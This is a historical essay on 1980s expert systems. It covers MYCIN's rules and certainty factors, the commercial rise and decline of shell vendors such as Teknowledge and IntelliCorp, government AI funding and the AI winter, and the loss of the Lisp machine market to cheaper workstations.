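# The collapse of expert systems in the late 1980s, and why hand-built knowledge never regained its central place in AI

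## What were expert systems, and what did their builders expect from them?

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a narrow field, such as the choice of an antibiotic, by applying rules taken from human experts. Researchers at Stanford University built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s, expert systems were the leading approach in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies sold them and the tools for making them, and governments in the United States, Japan and Europe funded research. The industry began to collapse around 1987, along with the makers of specialized computers for the programming language Lisp. AI later recovered with programs that learn from large amounts of data, and hand-written rules never regained their central place.

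An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about a field, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them to a particular case. The engine contains no knowledge of the field, so people can add or correct a rule without rewriting the program. A Stanford team began MYCIN in the early 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections. It separated the two parts more fully than any earlier AI program, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the project edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe.

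### A rule, and two ways of running it

MYCIN's knowledge base grew to about 500 rules. One that appears in full in the account by van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, comes to this in plain English:

> If the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.

The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups. Bacteroides is a kind of gut bacterium. The number 0.6 measures how strongly the findings support the conclusion.

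MYCIN runs such rules backward from a goal, a procedure called backward chaining. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism that a laboratory has grown from a patient's blood. The engine retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about an organism's identity, including the Bacteroides rule. That rule's first condition concerns the gram stain. If the result is not yet on record, finding it becomes a subgoal, and the engine retrieves any rules that draw conclusions about gram stains. If those rules don't determine the result, the program displays a question and the physician types "negative". The engine follows the same process to find the organism's shape and whether it needs oxygen. When all three conditions are met, the engine records Bacteroides as a candidate with a certainty of 0.6. It then moves to the next rule about identity, because several organisms can be candidates at once.

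The engine skips a rule if the physician cannot supply an answer it needs or if earlier answers have ruled out one of its conditions. For example, if the physician has reported a round organism, the engine will not ask about oxygen to test the Bacteroides rule.

Real chains of rules were longer than this. In one consultation that van Melle reproduces, question 34 was whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. A physician could type WHY to see the rule behind the question, which treated added penicillinase as weak evidence (0.4) that the organism was a contaminant. Typing WHY again showed the next rule up, which treated an organism from a normally sterile site, if it was not a contaminant, as strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease. A third WHY showed the rule that organisms causing significant disease need treatment. These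 explanations took little extra programming because the engine only had to display the rules it was already using. The builders thought them essential because they assumed that physicians would not take advice from a program they could not examine.

Forward chaining starts from the data instead. Take an invented order for a computer with one disk controller and six disk drives, and three rules:

- If an order has more than four drives and only one controller, add a second controller.
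- If an order has two controllers, add an expansion cabinet.
- If an order has an expansion cabinet, add a larger power supply.

At first only the rule about drives applies, and the engine adds a controller. The order now has two controllers, so the engine adds a cabinet, and then the power supply that the cabinet requires. No more rules apply, so the parts list is complete. The engine does all this without being given a goal beforehand. This suits configuration, because the order form contains all the facts from the start. In diagnosis, a physician could report hundreds of facts, most of them irrelevant, and working back from a goal limits the questions to those that might matter. Even so, a MYCIN consultation usually ran to 50 or 60 questions.

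The team wrote MYCIN in Lisp, a language that John McCarthy designed in the late 1950s for working with symbols and lists more than with numbers. Lisp makes no distinction between programs and data, so the program could run a rule as code and also read it, edit it or translate it into English. The builders could also test a changed rule without compiling it first. Many people considered Lisp too slow and too large for serious applications, but *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that saving days of development mattered more for a research project than saving seconds at run time. Speed became more important once companies tried to sell Lisp programs, and that created a market for computers designed around the language.

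### Certainty factors

The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules seldom spoke in certainties. They would say that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, as the project's members recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The team therefore attached a certainty factor to nearly every rule, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, the engine combines them like this:

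combined factor = X + Y × (1 − X)

Suppose the rule above supports Bacteroides at 0.6, and another rule, about where the organism entered the body, supports it at 0.5. The combined value is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result.

Doubt about the findings also lowers the certainty of the conclusion. If the physician is only 0.8 sure that the organism grows without oxygen, the engine takes the lowest certainty among the rule's three conditions, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.6. The rule then contributes 0.48, and the combined figure falls to 0.74.

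The first version of the engine could give a single opposing rule too much weight. It added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but one opposing rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 cutoff at which the program stopped considering it. From about 1977, van Melle's revised formula divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which leaves the conclusion in this example at about 0.99.

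The arithmetic was poorly founded. Ten rules at 0.2 each combine to 0.89, so many weak pieces of evidence soon add up to near-certainty. The formula also treats every rule as separate evidence, so two rules that rest on the same fact count it twice unless their author allowed for it. The builders had tried to derive certainty factors from probability theory, but they conceded that this attempt was flawed in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1985 workshop paper, then showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the combining formulas. The team had considered a sounder scheme, but it required experts to estimate at least two quantities for every rule, which they could not or would not do.

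In practice, the flaws did little harm to MYCIN. When the team varied the numbers, it found that experts needed only four or five grades of strength, and that choosing 0.7 over 0.8 made little difference. The content of the rules mattered much more than the arithmetic that combined them.

### From DENDRAL to an empty shell

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, which the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg started at Stanford in the mid-1960s. Chemists used a mass spectrometer to break an unknown compound into fragments, and DENDRAL worked out which molecular structures could have produced them. Much of its knowledge of chemistry was at first written into ordinary Lisp code. Feigenbaum had got the idea of if-then rules from Allen Newell, who used them to model human thought, and the team later recoded much of DENDRAL's knowledge in that form.

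The medical project began as a more modest plan for a program that would watch hospital prescriptions and warn of unsuitable antibiotics. Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, worked on it with Buchanan and with Shortliffe, then a medical student. They soon saw that a program could not criticise a prescription unless it could choose an antibiotic itself. A consultation program that questioned the physician also meant they did not have to link three hospital computers. They first tried to represent the medical knowledge as a network of connected concepts. They switched to rules partly because Cohen and his colleague Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician, could follow a chain of rules and criticise it. Shortliffe would show them at each meeting what their latest rules led to.

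This way of working became an occupation, which Feigenbaum named knowledge engineering. A knowledge engineer interviews experts, writes what they know as rules, runs the rules on test cases and takes the mistakes back to the expert. Course notes in the University of Calgary's *Knowledge Based Systems* reproduce a session with TEIRESIAS, a companion program that helped physicians correct MYCIN. MYCIN had wrongly listed the bacterium Pseudomonas as a possible cause of an infection. The physician found that the rule responsible was correct, but it applied only when the organism's family was unknown. In this case the family should have been clear, but MYCIN had no rule that could establish it, so the remedy was to write one. The work was slow, and by 1984 MYCIN's builders were calling it the critical bottleneck in making expert systems.

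Because the inference engine contained no medical knowledge, the team could also remove MYCIN's medical rules and keep the rest. They called the result EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", a name that Lederberg suggested, according to a footnote in *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*. An expert system stripped of its rules so that others can add their own is called a shell. Researchers used EMYCIN to build PUFF, which interprets tests of lung function, and SACON, which advises engineers on structural analysis. The team stopped using EMYCIN for problems in which steps had to follow a strict sequence, and MYCIN's own procedure for selecting drugs never fitted the scheme.

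### How MYCIN compared with physicians

The best evidence that a few hundred rules could equal an expert came from a blinded trial published in 1979. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the choice of drugs for meningitis before the laboratory has identified the cause. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries used to run MYCIN. MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatments the patients had actually received brought the total to ten sets.

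Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" covers the first two grades.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
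|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings out of 80 separated it from the best faculty member, and those ratings were not independent because the same eight people judged the same ten cases. The trial supports the claim that MYCIN matched specialists at this task, but it was too small to show that MYCIN was better. The judges also disagreed a good deal. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

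Yu and colleagues credited the result first to the knowledge base, which covered more about meningitis than most physicians know. They also noted that a program does not forget rare diseases.

The team planned to try MYCIN on a hospital ward, but no one ever did. They retired the program's infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, the year before the results appeared. Few physicians wanted to type answers to 50 questions, some of which other computers in the building could have answered.

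### What the builders expected

Feigenbaum concluded from this work that a program's competence comes far more from its specific knowledge than from clever reasoning. Earlier AI researchers, especially Newell and Herbert Simon, had looked for general methods of problem-solving that would work in any field. MYCIN seemed to support Feigenbaum's view. Its builders reported some surprise that backward chaining, a simple and well-known method, was enough for expert-level performance, but they claimed only that their design had been sufficient for the job.

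Feigenbaum believed, and still believes, that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a capable professional's decisions, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in *Communications of the ACM*. If he was right, a small team could capture a specialist's skill at a price a company might well pay.

Two different expectations grew from this. The commercial one was that packages of rules would take over narrow work from scarce and expensive experts. XCON, which turned customers' orders for the computer maker DEC into workable configurations, started with 480 rules and became the standard example used to promote expert systems. Meeting this expectation required enough suitable problems, but not general intelligence. MYCIN's builders had fairly strict criteria for a suitable problem. The possible answers should form a list fixed in advance, the vocabulary should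 be limited, and the field should be narrow enough for people to write its rules in a reasonable time.

Supporters also hoped that hand-built knowledge would lead to much more general AI. If competence in one field comes from knowledge of that field, then a program with enough knowledge of everything might become generally intelligent. Doug Lenat, who started the Cyc project in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge by hand, expected such a program to eventually extend its knowledge by itself.

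MYCIN's success was weak evidence for this larger hope, because the program chose from a list of 120 organisms and had almost no knowledge of anything else. McCarthy once mischievously entered that a culture from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and MYCIN accepted the answer. Its builders had given it a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently none that connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

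## How big was the expert-systems business, and what collapsed?

For a few years companies spent heavily on expert systems, but the firms that sold them stayed small. Estimates of investment in the technology run to about $1 billion for 1985 alone, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares that boom with the present one. Sales of expert systems that year were only $74 million, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the decade's AI companies that took the figure from the business press. Most of the billion must have gone elsewhere, presumably to computers and to the systems that IBM, DEC, General Motors and other large firms were building for themselves.

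All of these numbers are rough estimates. Phillips charted the AI industry's revenue from 1983 to 1990 by averaging figures from several publications, and called the result a rough gauge because reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year. In 1986, forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Actual revenue was around $400 million, so the lowest forecast was five times the actual figure and the highest was thirty times.

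The closest look at expert systems alone is *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter edited by Paul Harmon. Harmon asked vendors for their sales, promised them anonymity and adjusted the answers until they roughly agreed, a method the newsletter called "less than scientific". It estimated that American vendors of expert-system tools took in $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, including their consulting. The research firm Ovum's estimate was about twice as high, which Harmon attributed to Ovum's overlooking discounts. In 1986 the business press had expected sales of $800 million by 1990.

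The publicity was out of proportion to these sums. Peter Friedland, who co-founded one of the leading vendors, recalled at a reunion of the industry's founders that almost 10,000 people came to the main international AI conference in 1985, about 8,500 of them for the trade show. The reunion's transcripts make up the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018).

### Four companies

The press nicknamed the market's four leading companies the Gang of Four. Each sold a shell for customers to fill with their own rules.

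| Company | Founded | Main shell | Money raised by 1986 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | ART | $15 million | Split in 1995; main part sold in 1999 or 2000 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | KEE | $29 million | Moved to other software in the 1990s |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | M.1 and S.1 | $17 million | Merged around the end of 1988; closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Knowledge Craft | $11 million | Sold to Logica in 1998 for $35 million |

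Twenty researchers, including Feigenbaum, started Teknowledge to sell the methods they had developed at Stanford. Its first product, M.1, ran on a personal computer and cost $12,000. Salespeople demonstrated it with a program that chose a wine to go with a meal. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a blog post by someone who had helped the company raise money, this Wine Advisor had about 40 rules. The blogger recalls asking for a more serious demonstration, but Teknowledge said it could not spare the people to build one. Customers who outgrew M.1 could buy the more powerful S.1, but the two were incompatible, so they had to rewrite their rules.

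In March 1986 investors still paid 81 times annual earnings for the shares Teknowledge sold to the public, although only a quarter of its recent sales had come from software. Then cheap shells for personal computers, such as the $99 VP-Expert, took away much of its market. In one quarter it lost $6.7 million on sales of $3.8 million and announced that it would cut 60 of its 200 employees, Tech Monitor reported. For all of 1988 it lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million, and it merged with American Cimflex, which supplied computer systems to factories.

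IntelliCorp began as IntelliGenetics, which sold software for analysing DNA. Friedland and Feigenbaum founded it with two Stanford biologists, and when it went public in December 1983, its prospectus was almost entirely about biology. Its shell, KEE, cost $60,000 and soon brought in more than the biology software did. By Friedland's figures, the company's revenue rose from a little over $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985. A second share offering raised over $22 million. Phillips gives revenue of $22 million for 1989 and a profit of almost $1 million, the company's last. In 1990 IntelliCorp started to move away from KEE. The change confused customers, who stopped buying. A $34 million sale of the company fell through the following year. IntelliCorp went on to make software for running large businesses. Its founders remember it closing in about 2002, but Senator says it sold its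 assets in 2019.

Inference had the fastest start. It launched ART in 1984 and within months was taking in about $1 million a month, according to Brad Allen, one of the engineers who built ART. American Express, its best-known customer, used ART to build a program that helped staff decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build, and Phillips reports that the savings in staff time alone gave American Express a yearly return of 45 to 67 percent on its investment. Another customer, NASA, decided ART was too expensive and wrote its own version. From 1988 to 1990 Inference made all of its profit from consulting. It recovered with a product for telephone support staff that searched past cases for one resembling the caller's problem, so customers didn't have to write rules. That business brought in $20 to $30 million a year.

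Carnegie Group came out of Carnegie Mellon University, and its founders included John McDermott, who designed XCON. It sold shares to DEC, Ford, Boeing and other large companies, which were also its main customers. Each wanted something different, so custom work made up 90 percent of its revenue in 1986. It had still not made a profit by 1989. New management made it profitable in the early 1990s, but it still depended on a few clients, and it lost 30 percent of its revenue in 1996 when a single contract was cancelled.

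### Why shells were hard to sell

The buyer of a shell still had to do most of the work. The main cost of an expert system was getting the knowledge and putting it into a usable form, as Senator points out, so companies wanted programs that already contained knowledge of their own field. If Feigenbaum was right that knowledge matters more than reasoning, a shell was the less valuable half of an expert system. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," he said in a later session of the Computer History Museum meeting. In 1987 Feigenbaum had asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message to take back to the United States, and was told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

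Few customers had the skills to build expert systems themselves. Phillips describes the shells as software designed by and for the best programmers in America's top computer science departments. Doug Lenat, who advised Inference, recalled that customers usually switched off ART's advanced features first because they didn't understand them, then found the rest too weak to be worth the cost. IntelliCorp trained its customers in apprenticeships at three times the usual price, but its own engineers still built most of the successful KEE systems or worked closely with the people who did.

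Lisp was another obstacle. An expert system in a business usually needed data from the company's other programs, and almost none of those were in Lisp. Someone had to write software to connect the two, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. Computing departments preferred to support as few languages and suppliers as possible. Feigenbaum once tried to get IntelliCorp's software out of the research group at the oil company Shell and into its main computing department. The department's manager, who had already struggled to get one new piece of software approved, thought adding Lisp was crazy. At first, many expert-system shells also needed a Lisp machine, an expensive workstation from makers such as Symbolics that were soon in trouble themselves.

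But Lisp cannot be the whole explanation. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it was switching to C, a language that companies did use, and its losses came afterwards. Neuron Data wrote its shell in C from the start and signed up more than 10,000 licensees. The company's former director of technical marketing told Phillips that customers built "cool" applications with the shell but never put any into regular use. At the 2018 meeting, Harmon made a similar point about another popular explanation, that the founders were academics. The people selling shells for personal computers and mainframes were not academics, and their market faded at about the same time.

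Phillips thinks finished systems would have done better, and names later companies that succeeded with software for one industry. In the 1980s, however, at least two vendors tried selling finished systems and failed. Palladian put the expertise of MIT management professors into a $95,000 program for finance directors. It raised more than $20 million in venture capital, never had revenue much above $3 million a year, and closed in May 1989. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial-planning program mainly through one insurer, Travelers. When a change in tax law ended that part of Travelers' business, the vendor's revenue fell at once from over $8 million to $2 million. Both programs originally ran on Lisp hardware, so they are not a clean test of whether finished systems could sell. But in 1990 Cutter Information Corp. described the early vendors of ready-made expert systems in general as failures.

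Feigenbaum's notes for the 2018 meeting suggest why neither approach worked well. Products broad enough for many customers were not powerful enough to solve their problems, and products narrow enough to be powerful had too few users.

Most vendors ended up as consultants, building systems for customers one at a time. By 1990 Texas Instruments, which also sold shells, was earning far more from consulting than from its tools. Consulting kept the companies in business, but their investors had paid for software businesses, which can make another copy of a program at almost no cost. A consulting firm can grow only by hiring more people.

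### The comparison with databases

Many of these difficulties were common to new software at the time. In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store records in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people doubted. University and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes of each, and start-ups with close ties to universities, including the database company Oracle, then sold the technologies. But relational databases became standard in large companies.

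The comparison counts against several explanations the founders offered in 2018. Feigenbaum had come to believe AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate managers. Haigh answered that someone would have become a billionaire from relational databases even if Oracle's Larry Ellison had not. Products could also succeed despite needing consultants. Friedland pointed out that large companies routinely spend several times the price of a business package from a supplier such as SAP on installing it.

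Database companies and expert-system companies differed most clearly in what their customers already had. Brian McCune, who built expert systems for the military, observed that database companies were replacing systems that already existed in every company in the world. Their customers had records to load and people who used them every day. A company that bought an expert-system shell had no rules to load, and might have no expert who could state them.

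Databases also had a common query language, SQL. Shells had no equivalent, and Denny Brown of Teknowledge thought this had held them back. McCune disagreed because he thought standards come only after a technology has had a lot of success. McCune's view seems better, since a shared format for rules would have done little to help a company that had no rules.

### Public money

Governments did much to inflate the boom. In 1981 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, in which the state, companies and universities were to make AI a reality by 1992. Feigenbaum, by then a co-founder of both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, presented the project as a major economic threat in a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain responded to Japan in the same year with the Alvey programme, which combined public and industry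 money for research on expert systems, chips, speech recognition and software engineering. The European Community set up the ESPRIT research programme.

The largest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 1983. According to Haigh, it rested on the assumption that existing methods in expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. DARPA promised Congress military applications and chose a self-driving vehicle as one test case. Phillips says the programme gave aerospace companies $700 million to become expert in AI.

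Some of this money reached the vendors as orders, which misled them about their market. Allen said that any start-up would envy Inference's early sales, but that they were "an illusion" because the buyers were all early adopters finding out what the technology could do. These buyers then decided that it was too expensive or that they could build it themselves.

The support then shrank. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing research towards high-performance numerical machines. Phillips considers the cuts a serious blow because DARPA's research money alone had made up a large part of the AI market. Chuck Williams of Inference remembered that many AI companies got into trouble in early 1987 as the government lost interest.

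DARPA's cuts probably worsened a decline that had already begun. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, a secondary account, reports that the agency's spending on expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, and fell to $3 million only in 1989–90. If those figures are right, these cuts came too late to explain why vendors were already failing in 1987, although DARPA's wider spending on AI and robotics had begun to fall by then. The amounts were also small compared with the vendors' combined income of about $100 million.

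Japan's Fifth Generation project fell short of its goals, and fears of Japanese dominance proved unfounded. A historian at the 2018 meeting asked whether this had ended American funding, and Feigenbaum said it had not. DARPA had supported AI since the 1960s, and in Feigenbaum's account it had used the Japanese project as an excuse to ask for more money.

### A forecast of winter

By August 1984, some researchers feared that expectations for AI had risen too high and would end in disaster. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion about the "deep unease" felt by people who had been in the field for more than about four years. The panel took place that month at the American AI association's conference in Austin, Texas, where Inference launched ART.

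Drew McDermott of Yale, not the McDermott who designed XCON, opened with a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to drive. The Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, and Japan's government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, and large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest. Nobody would get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

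McDermott called the scenario unlikely, but Haigh writes that events followed it closely. DARPA abandoned the vehicle, the Fifth Generation disappointed, and researchers renamed their work. Senator lists "decision support" and "machine intelligence" among the terms they used in funding proposals to avoid saying AI, and in 1990 Harmon expected "expert systems" to give way to "knowledge-based systems" within the year. McDermott was too gloomy about the start-ups. All four leading vendors still existed in some form when Phillips wrote in 1999, although none had grown as predicted.

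### Was it a collapse?

"Collapse" is a fair word for what happened to the vendors and their publicity. Several companies went out of business in 1987 and 1988, and others cut staff or rewrote their products to survive. Haigh traces the publicity using Google's counts of phrases in books. In the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence". Both fell steeply in the 1990s, and "expert systems" fell faster.

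Use of expert systems was evidently still spreading while the best-known vendors were failing. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97 percent of the papers describing them had appeared since 1986. Harmon's estimate in early 1990 was higher, at several hundred medium-sized or large systems and several thousand small ones. These sources don't show how long the systems lasted, since one that was in use when someone described it in 1988 might have been switched off by 1990. Papers also usually appear some time after a system is built, and companies are more likely to publish successes.

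Even the market for shells was still growing in 1989. By Harmon's figures, vendors' income rose 19 percent from 1988. The small tools for personal computers lost ground, but income from mainframe versions doubled to $22 million because they could run alongside a company's existing databases. Harmon concluded that "the AI winter is over" and that the surviving vendors could expect some prosperous years.

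They did not get them. IntelliCorp never made another profit in the period Phillips covers. In 1992 the two leaders in mainframe shells, Aion and AICorp, merged, and by 1995 a data-warehousing company had bought the merged company. By the 2018 meeting Harmon had changed position. He argued that there had never been demand for expert systems, since companies were still not asking for them decades later. Most of the other founders in the room disagreed.

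The collapse therefore seems to have come in two stages. The first, in 1987 and 1988, hit companies that depended on Lisp. The second, in the early 1990s, hit vendors that had chosen the right hardware and language. The second stage matters more for judging the method, because faults in the first products cannot explain it.

Historians disagree about whether the slump that began in the late 1980s was AI's first winter. In the usual account, which Senator follows, it was the second, and the first ran from the mid-1970s to 1980. A critical report by James Lighthill had led Britain to cut its AI funding in 1973, and DARPA reduced its support later in the decade. Haigh argues that the earlier winter never happened, because the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. At least seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977, and the recommended computer science curriculum gave AI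 a larger place in 1978 than in 1968. The later slump was far longer, in Haigh's view, and lasted about two decades. From 1995 to 2010, nobody received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work in AI.

Haigh argues persuasively that the later slump was different in kind from the cuts of the 1970s, which hurt laboratories, above all in Britain, but had hardly any AI industry to bring down. Still, saying that the earlier winter "never happened" goes too far for British researchers, who by Phillips's account took ten years to recover. The later slump was also uneven. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications rose in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and AI became a core part of the recommended American curriculum just as the vendors were failing. Some of the research that later revived the field also continued through those years, under names such as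 machine learning and pattern recognition.

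## Why did the makers of Lisp machines fail?

A Lisp machine was a workstation designed from the processor up to run Lisp, the language of most early expert systems. Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and others at MIT's AI laboratory had a prototype working by 1974. Two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), were founded in 1980 to sell the design, and Xerox and Texas Instruments later entered the market. By early 1993, LMI and Symbolics had gone bankrupt and the two larger companies had left the market, mainly because ordinary computers could by then run Lisp well enough and were much cheaper.

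### What the machines did better

Before the Lisp machine, MIT's researchers shared a PDP-10, a large DEC computer that switched rapidly between its users. Symbolics co-founder Dan Weinreb wrote in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen people shared about two megabytes of memory. Sharing works when each person needs only a small part of the computer, but Lisp programs were large and their users typed at them constantly. According to *LISP Machine Progress Report* (Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues, 1977), memory could not hold everyone's program at once, so the computer spent much of its time copying programs to and from disk, too slowly to keep up with the typing. The MIT group decided to give each user a whole processor, with its own memory and disk.

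The PDP-10 also limited the size of any one program. A computer finds items in memory by numbered addresses, and the PDP-10's were 18 bits long, enough for about 262,000 locations. The MIT design used 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million, or 64 times as many. Lengthening the PDP-10's addresses would have been difficult because Lisp builds its lists from pairs of addresses, and two 18-bit addresses exactly filled one of the computer's 36-bit words. Longer addresses would have taken two words per pair and, in Knight's view, required "drastic changes" to the software that ran Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, quotes this from Knight's thesis on the MIT machine.

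A Lisp variable can hold a number at one moment and a list at the next, so before adding two items the computer has to check that both are numbers. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions to do that. In the MIT design, every item carried a five-bit tag recording its type. Later Lisp machines checked the tags in hardware during the addition, so the check took almost no extra time. It also caught many programming mistakes as they happened.

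Lisp programs also constantly create and abandon lists. The system has to find the abandoned lists and reuse their memory. This job, called garbage collection, made programs on most computers pause noticeably. Symbolics gave its processors special instructions for it. Its chief executive, Russell Noftsker, said that programs ran faster with the company's garbage collector on than off.

Users probably loved the programming environment most. The whole operating system was written in Lisp, and for years customers could read and change it. A programmer could stop a running program, correct a mistake and resume it from the same point. Noftsker claimed that this made people ten times as productive as on a DEC VAX. He had machines to sell, but in 2007 Weinreb, then working with a large team of Lisp programmers on ordinary computers, still wished for a Lisp machine.

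Lisp machines were expensive. In *The LISP Machine*, Greenblatt (1975) aimed for about $70,000 per machine. Two years later the group estimated $80,000, and LMI charged $100,000 for its first machines. Those prices made sense while the alternative was a share of a computer that cost about a million dollars.

### Symbolics and the Sun workstation

Customers bought about $200 million worth of Lisp machines in 1986, Symbolics' best year. Phillips gives Symbolics 58 percent of that market, LMI 13 percent, Texas Instruments 12 percent and Xerox 9 percent. The revenue figures below come from Graylin and colleagues, with the totals added.

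| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Symbolics' product revenue fell by 45 percent in two years. Its total revenue fell by only 29 percent because income from services, such as training and consulting, doubled. But much of that income presumably came from people who already owned a Symbolics machine, so it could not grow for long without new sales.

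By 1988 a system in Symbolics' main 3600 series cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Sun Microsystems' workstations that could run Lisp started at $14,000. They could also run the growing range of programs written for the Unix operating system, so a company could spread the cost of a Sun over other work. Knight, who had joined Symbolics, later told Phillips that its machines cost about twice as much as comparable Suns and were still much better to work on.

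Lisp machines were no longer reliably faster than other computers. Between October 1987 and January 1989, Richard Acuff timed two Lisp programs on 22 systems for Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory (KSL). One was SOAR, a general problem-solving program, solving a sliding-tile puzzle. The table shows how long each system took to run SOAR and to compile it (translate it into the processor's own instructions).

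| System | Kind | Run (seconds) | Compile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun 4/260 | Ordinary workstation | 58 | 307 |
| TI Explorer II Plus | Lisp machine | 62 | 78 |
| Compaq 386 | Personal computer | 126 | 386 |
| Sun 3/60 | Ordinary workstation | 187 | 569 |
| Symbolics 3645 | Lisp machine | 193 | 252 |
| Symbolics MacIvory | Lisp board for a Macintosh | 339 | 906 |
| DEC MicroVAX III | Ordinary workstation | 454 | 423 |
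| Xerox 1186 | Lisp machine | 1,519 | 1,800 |

The faster Sun ran SOAR more than three times as fast as the Symbolics 3645, and even a personal computer beat the Symbolics. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 3645 was a 1985 model with 8 megabytes of memory to the Sun's 32, according to Shortliffe's list of test machines in *Lisp Performance Studies*. But Acuff found that shortage of memory hardly affected these tests, and Symbolics' newer MacIvory was slower still. Results also depended on the program, and Texas Instruments' Explorer II machines beat the Suns on the second program tested.

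Special hardware evidently still had some advantages, especially in compiling, which a programmer does many times a day. The Explorer II Plus compiled SOAR almost four times as fast as the Sun. But Acuff thought that once a machine was fast enough, buyers would almost always choose on price, compatibility and software, and by 1988 several ordinary machines were fast enough. DEC's were not, so Sun's probably harmed the makers of Lisp machines more.

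Better compilers were one reason for the change. In *Lisp*, Richard Gabriel compared Lisp with C on a Sun in 1987 and found that three small test programs took between 90 and 107 percent as long in Lisp as in C. Gabriel worked for Lucid, a company that sold Lisp for Suns, and ran the tests without the kind of garbage collector that avoids pauses. Still, ten years earlier few people would have expected Lisp to come close to C's speed. Common Lisp, a standard version introduced in 1984, also made it easier to move programs between makes of computer. Within four years nearly every major computer company offered it.

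The other reason was the price of chips. The workstation makers could use processors from Motorola, Intel and IBM, which kept getting faster and cheaper. Symbolics designed its own, but all the Lisp machine makers together had sold only about 7,000 machines by 1988. Withington (1991) explained that this was too few to pay for the latest manufacturing methods, so Lisp machines always lagged a few generations behind. Even a very well-run company would have found it hard to close that gap.

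### Defence money, software and management

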